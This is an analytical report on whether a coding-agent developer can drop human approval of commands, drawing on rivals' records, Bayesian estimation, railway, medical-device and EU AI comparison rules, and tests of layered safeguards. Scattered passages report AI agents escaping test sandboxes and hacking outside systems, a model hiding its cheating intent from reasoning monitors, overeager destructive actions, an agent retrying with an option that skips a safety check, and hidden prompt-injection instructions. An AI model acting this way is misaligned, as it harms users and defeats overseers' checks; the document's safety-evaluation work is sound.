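The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, allows an engineer to rely on a component's history if the component is "proven in use". Under the 2010 edition, the component must have a clearly restricted and specified function, and its history must belong to a specific configuration. The earlier conditions of use, including the environment, connections to other systems and operators, must be the same as the planned ones, or close enough. Where they differ, the engineer has to analyse and test the effect of the difference. The records must also show that dangerous failures stayed below the required rate, which takes an effective system for reporting them.

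The rivals' two million sessions would probably not meet the standard's conditions. An agent that can run almost any command a user describes does not have a restricted function. The sessions also come from four different products rather than one configuration, and the developer cannot inspect how the rivals collect reports of harm. The standard does not govern ordinary coding tools, so failing its conditions has no legal effect here. But engineers wrote those conditions for the same inference the developer wants to make, usually about much simpler components.

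Meeting the conditions would not make every claim possible either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that, according to the standard itself, statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that, by 2011, users of the standard still could not agree on how reliable a system must be if its makers had followed the recommended practices.

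### Combining the rivals' record with the developer's own

Rejecting the rivals' experience altogether would waste information. Nuclear engineers draw on the industry's larger record when one plant has too little history to estimate how often a part fails. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance, Martz and colleagues, 2003), published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission as NUREG/CR-6823, explains how to combine industry and plant data by Bayesian methods. The analyst uses the industry data to set a prior, which describes how plausible different failure rates are before looking at the plant, and then updates the estimate with the plant's own data.

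In a common version of the method, two numbers describe the prior. The first, a, works like the count of incidents already seen, and the second, b, like the number of sessions in which they occurred. If the developer then observes x incidents in n sessions of its own, its new estimate of the rate is (a + x)/(b + n).

Suppose, for this example only, that the rivals had two incidents in their two million sessions, and that the developer has run a trial of 200,000 sessions without approval. If all five agents were identical, a would be 2 and b would be 2,000,000. But agents differ, so their incident rates probably do too, and the developer does not know how its own agent's rate compares with the others. It can account for this uncertainty by keeping the same average rate but giving it less weight, for instance by setting a to 0.5 and b to 500,000.

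| Result of the developer's trial | Estimate if all agents are identical | Estimate if agents differ |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 45 a year | 36 a year |
| One incident | 68 a year | 107 a year |

When agents differ, the developer's own results matter more, whether good or bad. The two million sessions at other companies then count for only as much as half a million of its own. In practice, an analyst would estimate the weight from how much the rivals' rates vary, which requires separate figures for each rival rather than a single total. The handbook also advises checking whether a plant's data are consistent with the prior before combining them. One incident in 200,000 sessions is five times the rivals' average, so the developer should find out why before combining its data with theirs.

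With no incidents anywhere, the choice of prior has a large effect. Two standard priors, both intended to express ignorance, give estimates of 25 and about 12 incidents a year from the same two million clean sessions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) cites such conflicts as one reason to use whatever real information is available. It adds that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three on similar grounds, because combining several worst-case figures gives a result far more pessimistic than any one of them.

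If the developer compares a worst-case rate for the agent without approval with an average rate for the agent with it, approval will look better than it is. The developer should use 75 a year to show what the rivals' record cannot rule out. To compare the options, it should use a best estimate with a range of uncertainty, corrected for unreported harm and missing safeguards.

### Models that change and attackers who adapt

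All these methods assume that the future resembles the past. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and says it assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. AI developers, however, release new models every few months. Suppose each of the four rivals split its 500,000 sessions equally among four successive models. The four rivals' newest models would then have only 500,000 sessions between them. If we count only those sessions, the limit rises from 1.5 to six incidents per million sessions, or 300 incidents a year.

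Older sessions are still some evidence about a new model, because it often shares much of its training and tools with the last one. But an update can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seemed to be the only way to be confident in a fix.

A change in training can affect how much harm people notice, as well as how much occurs. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe penalising a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide the intention but still cheated at a significant rate.

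Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have recorded a large improvement and missed much of the cheating that continued. The experiment used coding tasks, where cheating is usually far less serious than deleting a database. Still, the result is a problem for the correction for unreported harm, which multiplies the limit by a fixed factor. If detection gets worse from one model to the next, a developer that keeps using the old factor will underestimate the risk, and the count of incidents may fall because fewer are detected.

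The record of isolated test environments also depended on the models tested in them. AI developers commonly test risky abilities in environments meant to keep agents away from outside systems. In July 2026 this isolation failed at OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

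A developer could have cited years of tests at other companies as evidence that such isolation was good enough. Many of those tests would have been uninformative, because a model that lacks the ability or a reason to break out does not test the isolation. The number of agents tested could also be misleading. If agents can share what they find, a thousand agents are not a thousand independent trials, and many can misbehave at once after a long run without incidents.

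Attackers are another reason not to assume that future use will resemble past use. Ordinary use reaches a weak point only by chance, but an attacker searches for one and then returns to it. Suppose a particular sentence, hidden in a file the agent reads, makes it send passwords to a stranger. Ordinary users might never write that sentence in a billion sessions. Once an attacker discovers it, the agent may fail every time the attacker uses it, and others may copy the method.

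Two million clean sessions may mean only that nobody had yet tried to attack the products. Removing human approval can give people a reason to try, since a hidden instruction is more useful to an attacker when no one has to approve the resulting command. The rivals' record is somewhat better evidence if their products were attractive targets and skilled testers attacked them without success. Even then, the developer would need to know what the testers tried and which version they attacked, and could not learn either from more ordinary sessions.

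## Deciding whether the other system is similar enough

Even a long, well-reported record at the four rivals is evidence about the developer's agent only if the agents are alike in the ways that affect safety. The argument is an analogy: the rivals' agents are safe without human approval and the developer's agent is like them, so it will be safe without approval too.

### What the comparison has to show

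The conclusion follows only if five things are true. The systems must do the same job and be able to cause the same kinds of harm. People must use them under the same conditions. Both must have the same remaining safeguards once approval is no longer required. The rivals' agents must also be acceptably safe themselves, because matching an unsafe product does not make a system safe.

Overall resemblance is a poor guide to whether two systems are similar enough. Two coding agents may run on the same AI model and look identical on screen, yet one can delete only the files in a project folder while the other can delete a company's customer records. The features that matter also depend on the harm. The risk of losing files depends on what the agent can write to and whether anyone keeps backups, while the risk of leaking passwords depends on what it can read and where it can send data. A rival's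 agent can be a good comparison for one harm and useless for another. Some differences also favour the developer, for instance if it backs up every file before an edit and its rivals don't.

Regulators of railways and medical devices have turned this reasoning into written tests, as have the experts who drafted the European Union's code for advanced AI models. The tests differ most in what happens when the two systems are not quite the same.

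### Reference systems on European railways

A railway company in the EU that wants to change its trains, track or procedures must follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). If the change matters enough for safety, the company has to identify the hazards and show that each is under control. It can show this by following a code of practice, by comparing its system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk directly. A code of practice here means a written set of rules, normally one that the railway industry widely recognises, so a habit that several companies share would not count.

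For a comparison, the company needs a reference system, which the regulation defines as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". The system must meet four conditions:

1. It has already proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval today in the country where the company is making the change.
2. It has similar functions and similar connections to other systems.
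3. Its operators use it under similar operational conditions.
4. It works in a similar physical environment.

The requirement that the system would still win approval rules out old equipment that survives only because it was there before the current rules.

If a reference system meets all four conditions, the company may treat the risks from the hazards that system covers as acceptable without estimating them. But the company has to identify the safety requirements that keep the reference system safe, using that system's safety analyses or safety record, and adopt them. For example, a developer that cited a rival's sandboxed agent under such a rule would have to sandbox its own agent too.

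The developer can still use the comparison if its system differs from the reference system, but it must also address every difference. Suppose its agent can reach live databases and its rivals' agents cannot. The developer would have to show that its agent is at least as safe as theirs despite this difference, and the rivals' record cannot show that. It could find another reference system that has database access, point to a recognised code of practice, or estimate the risk itself. If none of these showed that its agent was as safe, it would have to add a safeguard for the difference, such as keeping human approval for database commands.

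An independent assessor checks the work. The company may disagree with the assessor's conclusions, but it must justify and document the disagreement. When the company judges whether a change is significant, it must also count recent safety-related changes it dismissed as minor. This makes it harder to remove a protection in a series of steps that each look too small to examine.

### Substantial equivalence for medical devices

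American regulators rely on comparison far more heavily. Most medical devices reach the U.S. market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the decisions in order:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? If not, the comparison fails.
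2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the comparison fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, the new device is equivalent and the review ends.
4. If the technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the comparison fails.
5. If it doesn't, are the manufacturer's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

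The fourth decision, whether the new device raises different questions of safety or effectiveness, is the most useful one for AI developers. A different question is one that did not apply to the predicate and is a significant concern for the new device. The FDA gives the example of a tool for dissecting embryos. If the predicate works mechanically and the new tool uses electrical energy, such as a laser, the manufacturer has to consider how heat affects the embryo, which was not a concern with the predicate. The manufacturer must then take another route. For high-risk devices this is usually premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show independently that the device is safe and effective. A railway company in the same position could keep the comparison for everything else and analyse the new hazard separately.

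The FDA also forbids "split predicates", in which a manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. By the same logic, a developer could not cite one rival's agent because it does the same job and another's because it has the same permissions. A single agent would have to match on both. For a device, a change of setting, such as from hospital to home, can count as a new intended use.

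The test is more lenient in practice than it looks. New devices commonly differ in technology from their predicates, yet the FDA says it rarely rejects a device at the fourth decision. It expects more evidence for larger differences, but in 2014 its main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

The test is weakest at establishing whether the predicate is itself safe. Many devices that were on sale before 28 May 1976, when the current system began, can serve as predicates. The law excludes a device that the FDA has taken off the market, or that a court has found to be mislabelled or adulterated. It does not exclude a device merely because its manufacturer had to recall it.

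### What happened to devices cleared by comparison

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal JAMA by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues, examined all 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products likely to cause grave harm or death. The researchers could trace predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Manufacturers had also used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. For 50 of the 104, at least one of the newer devices also had a Class I recall.

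The researchers picked devices that had already failed, so these percentages don't show that a recalled predicate is dangerous. To test that, they compared devices descended from recalled predicates with devices descended from matched predicates. Devices in the first group were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

Such recalls are rare, so a sixfold increase can still leave a small risk. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 Class I recalls among 3,194 devices, or 0.3%. Multiplying that rate by 6.4 gives about 2%, although rates for other kinds of device may be quite different.

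A companion study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics*, examined devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled themselves. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because faults in those predicates had more time to appear.

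Kadakia called the rule a loophole that lets safety problems spread for years, The Hill reported. His co-author Harlan Krumholz told Healthcare Purchasing News that the law is at fault, not the FDA, and another co-author, Joseph Ross, said in Medical Xpress (2023) that only Congress could close the loophole. The FDA replied that it already acts, and can refuse clearance, when a new device relies on a recalled predicate and has not fixed the root cause of the recall. This approach is sensible, since a recall over a faulty battery is little reason to doubt a new device with a different battery. But if it worked reliably, a sixfold difference would be hard to explain.

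Timing is part of the explanation. Fierce Biotech reports that only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the newer device. In other cases the fault came to light when the newer device was already on sale. Banning recalled predicates would not have prevented those clearances. Someone would have had to review the newer device again once its predicate failed.

Defenders of the 510(k) route can also point to the recall record of the alternative, full premarket approval. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls. Because premarket approval is for the most dangerous devices, this doesn't show that comparison is the safer method, but it does show that independent review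 before sale doesn't guarantee safety. A later JAMA study, described by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, found no major consistent link between the clinical evidence available before approval and serious recalls.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls were uncommon, but they came soon after clearance and mostly involved products that lacked clinical validation. The researchers suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

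Comparisons can also form long chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of mesh implants and examined the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two dated from before 1976, and the FDA's website had no safety information about them. Six had no public summary. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details and presented no clinical data. Suppose each product in a chain is 5% riskier than the one before it, and nobody notices. After ten comparisons, the risk is 63% higher than it was for the original product. AI developers could build such a chain within a year or two if each justifies relaxing a safeguard by citing the last developer that did so.

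### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison rule written specifically for AI. Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act. The rule lets them check a model less if it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". They apply the rule separately to each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

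The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or its developer must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the developer relying on it must have "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

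The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. If the developer has limited information about the reference model, it must allow a wider safety margin.

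If a model passes, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model passes for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the routine six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office and may not have to publish a summary of the report.

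The developer must still run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and explain in its report how the model meets the conditions. The rule doesn't excuse it from any safeguard needed to keep the risk acceptable. Removing one would be a known difference from the reference model, and the new model could lose its status as a result.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This rule seems important because, in the 510(k) figures, a predicate's fault often emerged only after a newer device had relied on it.

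The Code does not restrict reference models to a developer's own products, so a rival's model could in theory qualify, but the developer would need enough visibility into it. The Code assumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models and into any model for which it has all the information a full risk assessment would need, including the weights. Rivals that sell access to closed models don't share their weights. A developer could try to argue that it knows enough anyway, but published test results and a system card would fall well short of what the Code describes.

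A rival's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is a more realistic candidate, but the developer may still not know how the rival trained it or what safeguards it used. The model must also meet the condition on dates or assessment. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all major publishers of open-weight models, are not among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so their newer models may have no report with the AI Office. Their models from before July 2025 could still meet the condition, but a developer's newest model would usually outscore them. The rule is therefore useful mainly for comparing a developer's smaller models with its own earlier ones.

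A separate provision does take rivals' models into account. A developer need not follow the Code's security measures against theft for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are public. The exemption is based on the assumption that thieves gain little from stealing a model less capable than one they can download. It doesn't require the public model to be safe or imply that the two models are equally safe.

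### Ariane 5

Engineers can misjudge whether two systems are similar enough even when they know the earlier one thoroughly. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. According to the Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement was almost the same as the one on Ariane 4, especially in its software.

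The software converted certain measurements from one number format to another, and it would halt if a value was too large for the new format. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of those three was related to horizontal velocity. Its margin was large enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the value went out of range and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and failed at almost the same moment. This was a common-cause failure, in which several protections fail together for the same reason.

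The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against flight-path data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated signals from the new flight path would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but decided against it in 1992. The Board accepted the reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

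The calculation that failed wasn't needed during flight. It belonged to a function that kept running after lift-off on earlier Ariane rockets so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure, but the engineers kept the function, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

Under the railway test, the new flight path would have counted as a difference in operational conditions, so someone would have had to show that the unit was still safe. The Board also recommended that every critical device come with a statement of its operating limits. When AI developers drop a safeguard, they seldom publish the limits within which that decision applies. For example, a rival may have removed human approval because its agent could edit only one folder, but never recorded that the decision depended on this restriction.

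### Comparing the coding agents

Suppose the developer now compares its agent with those of its four rivals and finds these differences, all invented:

| | Rivals' agents | Developer's agent | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | About 20 commands a session | A newer model that takes on longer tasks, with about 40 commands a session | Measure how often its own model proposes dangerous commands |
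| Permissions | Files in one project folder | Project files, and live databases in 4% of sessions | Analyse database access separately, or keep approval for it |
| Users | Mostly individual programmers | Mostly large companies with valuable data | Estimate the harm from one incident, and test against deliberate attacks |
| Monitoring | Staff can see dangerous activity and stop the agent within minutes | Logs that nobody reads until a customer complains | Build equivalent monitoring first, or show that the agent is as safe without it |

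The difference in capability makes the rivals' record weaker evidence, even if the agents are equally safe per command. The rivals' two million clean sessions contain as many commands as one million of the developer's, so the upper limit at 95% confidence doubles from 1.5 to 3 serious incidents per million sessions, or from 75 to 150 a year. If the newer model makes fewer mistakes per command, its true rate could still be lower than the rivals', but only the developer's own tests can establish that.

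Database access is a more basic problem. None of the rivals' sessions involved a live database, so their record gives no upper bound on how often an agent would damage one. Under the FDA's approach, database access would probably raise a different question of safety, and the comparison would fail for the whole agent. The developer could restore the comparison by selling a version without database access.

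The Code of Practice covers models, not the products built on them, so it would not directly govern an approval prompt. Its visibility condition is still a good way to check the table, because the developer may have had to piece together the rivals' column from documentation and announcements.

The railway test gives the most practical result. The developer could measure its model's error rate, test the agent against attackers and set up monitoring. If it could then show that its agent edits project files at least as safely as its rivals' agents do, it could stop requiring approval in the 48 million sessions a year that involve only project files. It would still require approval for database commands in the other two million.

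## Analysing one's own system without the safeguard

After comparing its agent with its rivals', the developer knows where its own differs, but it still doesn't know how much protection human approval gives its customers. To find out, it has to analyse its own system in six steps:

1. Find out why the company introduced the safeguard.
2. List every hazard the safeguard acts on, including any that nobody had in mind at the time.
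3. For each hazard, identify what else would prevent or limit the harm.
4. Test the system with the safeguard off, in a setting where it can't hurt anyone.
5. Estimate how much the risk would rise.
6. Compare the result with a limit.

The developer should choose the limit before it starts the analysis, because anyone who already has the result will be tempted to pick a limit that allows it. For example, it might accept at most five serious incidents a year and reject any single change that adds more than one. Nuclear regulators also look at both the total and the increase. With a limit on the total alone, the developer could use up its whole margin on one convenient change.

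### What approval protects against

The original reason for a safeguard is usually in a design note, an incident report or a promise to a customer, and may be quite specific. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. It lists three other reasons an agent might do something dangerous: an honest mistake about what a command will affect, a hidden instruction from an attacker, and a goal of the agent's own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice.

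These causes are a good start for a list of hazards, but approval does more than let users refuse commands. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats confirming a step, interrupting the agent and explaining an action as separate mechanisms of oversight, and an approval prompt provides a little of each. People also learn from the prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that they understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review. A user who no longer sees the commands may understand less about what happened when something goes wrong.

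For the coding agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | What approval contributes | What else covers it | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes more than the user asked | The user may refuse | Monitor, restricted permissions, backups | Work done since the last backup |
| The agent mistakes a live database for a test copy | The user may recognise the name | Monitor and permissions, if the database has the right label | Databases with the wrong label |
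| A hidden instruction makes the agent send out passwords | The user may notice the destination | Monitor, limits on network access | Sites the agent may normally contact |
| The agent repeats one error many times | Each wait slows it down | Nothing | Everything, until the developer limits the agent's speed |
| Nobody knows who authorised a command | Each click leaves a record | Nothing | Everything, until the developer keeps a separate log |

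The last two gaps take little effort to close, but a developer that counted only the dangerous commands users refuse would miss both.

### How much risk the removal adds

Suppose, as before, that one session in 100,000 contains a dangerous command, or 500 a year. Since comparing itself with its rivals, the developer has installed an automated monitor that stops 98% of these commands. Restricted permissions stop 90%, and human approval stops 60%. These figures are invented.

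The monitor misses 10 of the 500 commands. If the layers fail independently, permissions stop nine of those 10, leaving one serious incident a year. Approval would stop 60% of the remainder, reducing the expected number to 0.4. Removing approval therefore adds an expected 0.6 incidents a year.

Now suppose that permissions still stop 90% of dangerous commands overall, but only half of those the monitor misses. Five commands a year then get past both layers, so the developer can expect five incidents a year without approval and two with it.

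| Share of the monitor's misses that permissions stop | Incidents a year with approval | Without approval | Added by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as independence implies | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| None | 4.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Each safeguard's success rate, measured alone, is the same in all three rows, so a developer that tested the layers separately would find 98%, 90% and 60% every time and couldn't tell whether removal would add 0.6 incidents or six. Only the first row meets both of the developer's limits. In the second, the total just reaches five and the increase is three times what the developer had decided to allow.

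Removing approval lets through an additional number of dangerous commands equal to the number that every other layer misses, multiplied by the share of those that approval stops. The developer needs to measure both, and a list of separate success rates includes neither.

### Why safeguards fail together

Suppose a customer labels a live database as a test copy. The permission system then gives the agent full access and the monitor allows a deletion, both because of the label. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that shut down both of Ariane 5's identical inertial reference units. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes the extreme case, in which ten safeguards each fail one time in ten but always at the same time, so nine add no protection.

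Most real cases are somewhere between that and independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that judge the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of dangerous inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the risk if the safeguards fail independently, and the second is the extra risk from failing together. In the example, p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.1, so the first term is 0.002, or one incident a year. A correlation of 0.19, which people would normally call weak, raises the result to 0.01, or five a year. The effect is large because good safeguards rarely fail, so a few failures with a shared cause soon outnumber the times both fail by coincidence.

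Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether checks on agents' actions fail independently, using 560 actions that the checks should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in a command's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and they in fact missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Judges from different companies failed together about as often as judges from the same company.

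The near-perfect result for rules plus a judge is based on seven cases that both missed, and Yang does not claim to have established independence. Nobody was adapting attacks to the checks, and the actions came from the project that wrote the rules. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently. A layer can also be independent and still perform poorly. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in one set, mostly cloud and infrastructure tasks they didn't cover.

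Human programmers show the same tendency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also describes a study of twelve AI models in which combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

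A developer that replaces approval with a second AI reviewer may therefore gain much less than the reviewer's own score suggests. Improving an existing layer can also help less than that layer's score suggests. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule layer missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but any three of the AI judges would between them have stopped every action the new rules caught.

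### Testing with approval off

The UK government's AI Security Institute evaluates safeguards against misuse, such as filters that stop a model from helping with weapons. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step plan in which the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence on whether they are good enough, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example in which testers attack the safeguards, and the developer uses the effort this takes to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would prevent.

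Most of the coding agent's hazards are accidents, so an attacker's effort is the wrong measure for them. The order of work is still useful, because a block rate of 98% means little until the developer has said what the monitor must achieve and how its misses lead to harm.

The developer can run the test by copying a typical customer's set-up, filling it with fake databases and passwords, and planting dangerous commands that resemble those in its incident log. It must isolate the copy properly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Every layer should check every command, even one that another layer has already blocked. In normal operation, a command blocked by the monitor goes no further, so the developer never learns whether permissions would also have stopped it.

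This takes many planted commands, because the permissions are tested only on those the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 2%, 100 commands leave about two for that test, and 1,000 leave about 20. If permissions stop 18 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 68% to 99%, which implies between 0.1 and 3.2 serious incidents a year without approval. At the upper end, removing approval would add 1.9 incidents a year, more than the developer's limit allows. With 10,000 commands and the same proportions, the upper estimate of added incidents falls to about 0.9.

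The monitor may also depend on the human whom the developer wants to remove. Yang's judges could refer an action to a person instead of blocking it. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches, but 9.8% if they didn't. Suppose the developer's monitor also counts referrals in its 98% catch rate, and would block only 90% without a person to refer to. Removing approval would then leave five incidents a year rather than one, even if the monitor and permissions fail independently.

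The developer should finish by running whole sessions with all the remaining safeguards in place, because an agent can respond to a block by trying something else. Anthropic describes an agent that, after its software release failed a safety check, tried again with an option that skips the check. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested defences against jailbreaks and found that, in every comparison precise enough to tell, measuring the defences separately understated how many attacks got through when they were combined.

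### How well people check commands

The 60% success rate for approval is close to the average in one published study but far above that study's result for one type of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They stopped 79% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hazard.

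Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is closer to the developer's situation, and its testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the developer's approvers refuse the same share, removing approval adds 0.14 incidents a year when the other layers fail independently, and 0.68 in the case shown in the second row of the table.

A less prominent result from that experiment matters more for deciding whether to add human approval to an automated check, or to remove it. Anthropic's automated check, run on the same commands, missed 116 of them. The testers stopped six of those, or 5%. If the check and the testers had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Six is a small number, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

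One possible reason for the overlap is that the person and the check are often given the same text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an agent that runs a script supplied with a project. The script tries to send out a file of secrets, but the command doesn't show this. On the benchmark where the difference was largest, harm occurred in 62.7% of dangerous tasks with the check built into Claude Code, and in 6.9% with a checker that was also given what each command did. On another benchmark, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%. A user who saw only the command would have had as little information as the built-in check.

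Anthropic's results also vary with the test. Its check stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, often because it treated something the user had said as consent to more than the user meant. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

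Few people seem to stay that careful for long. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved.

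The developer can't assume that users who review an agent's code carefully will be as careful when they approve its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The developer can't rely on users' own impressions of the agent's work either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks in which an agent sometimes left a defect that the standard checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

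Approval rates are harder to interpret than these experiments. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click without reading. But nearly all commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve almost all of them. A comparison within the same product is more informative. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual commands. This isn't conclusive either, because users may reject a safe plan simply because they dislike it.

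Finally, approval can't stop a command that no one is asked to approve. If a quarter of sessions bypass the prompts, as Anthropic found, and users stop 60% of the dangerous commands they see, approval stops only 45% of all dangerous commands.

### When removal makes the system safer

A safeguard can be useless, it can cause harm, or it can take effort away from better ones. Each of these is a good reason to remove it, and each needs its own evidence.

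To prove that approval is useless, the developer must show that it stops almost nothing that the other layers miss. A low refusal rate doesn't prove this, because a rare refusal might prevent the worst incident of the year. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them. The developer could do this with consenting customers, using harmless imitations of commands that got past the monitor and permissions in its tests. If users stopped 5% of them, as in Anthropic's experiment, removing approval would add 0.05 to 0.25 incidents a year in the first two rows of the table.

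Approval requests can cause harm by wearing out reviewers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter passed on only the riskiest 72% of actions, this fell to 22%. The result depends on the assumed decline, which Turan did not measure in real people, but it shows how asking less often could make a system safer. Google DeepMind also anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

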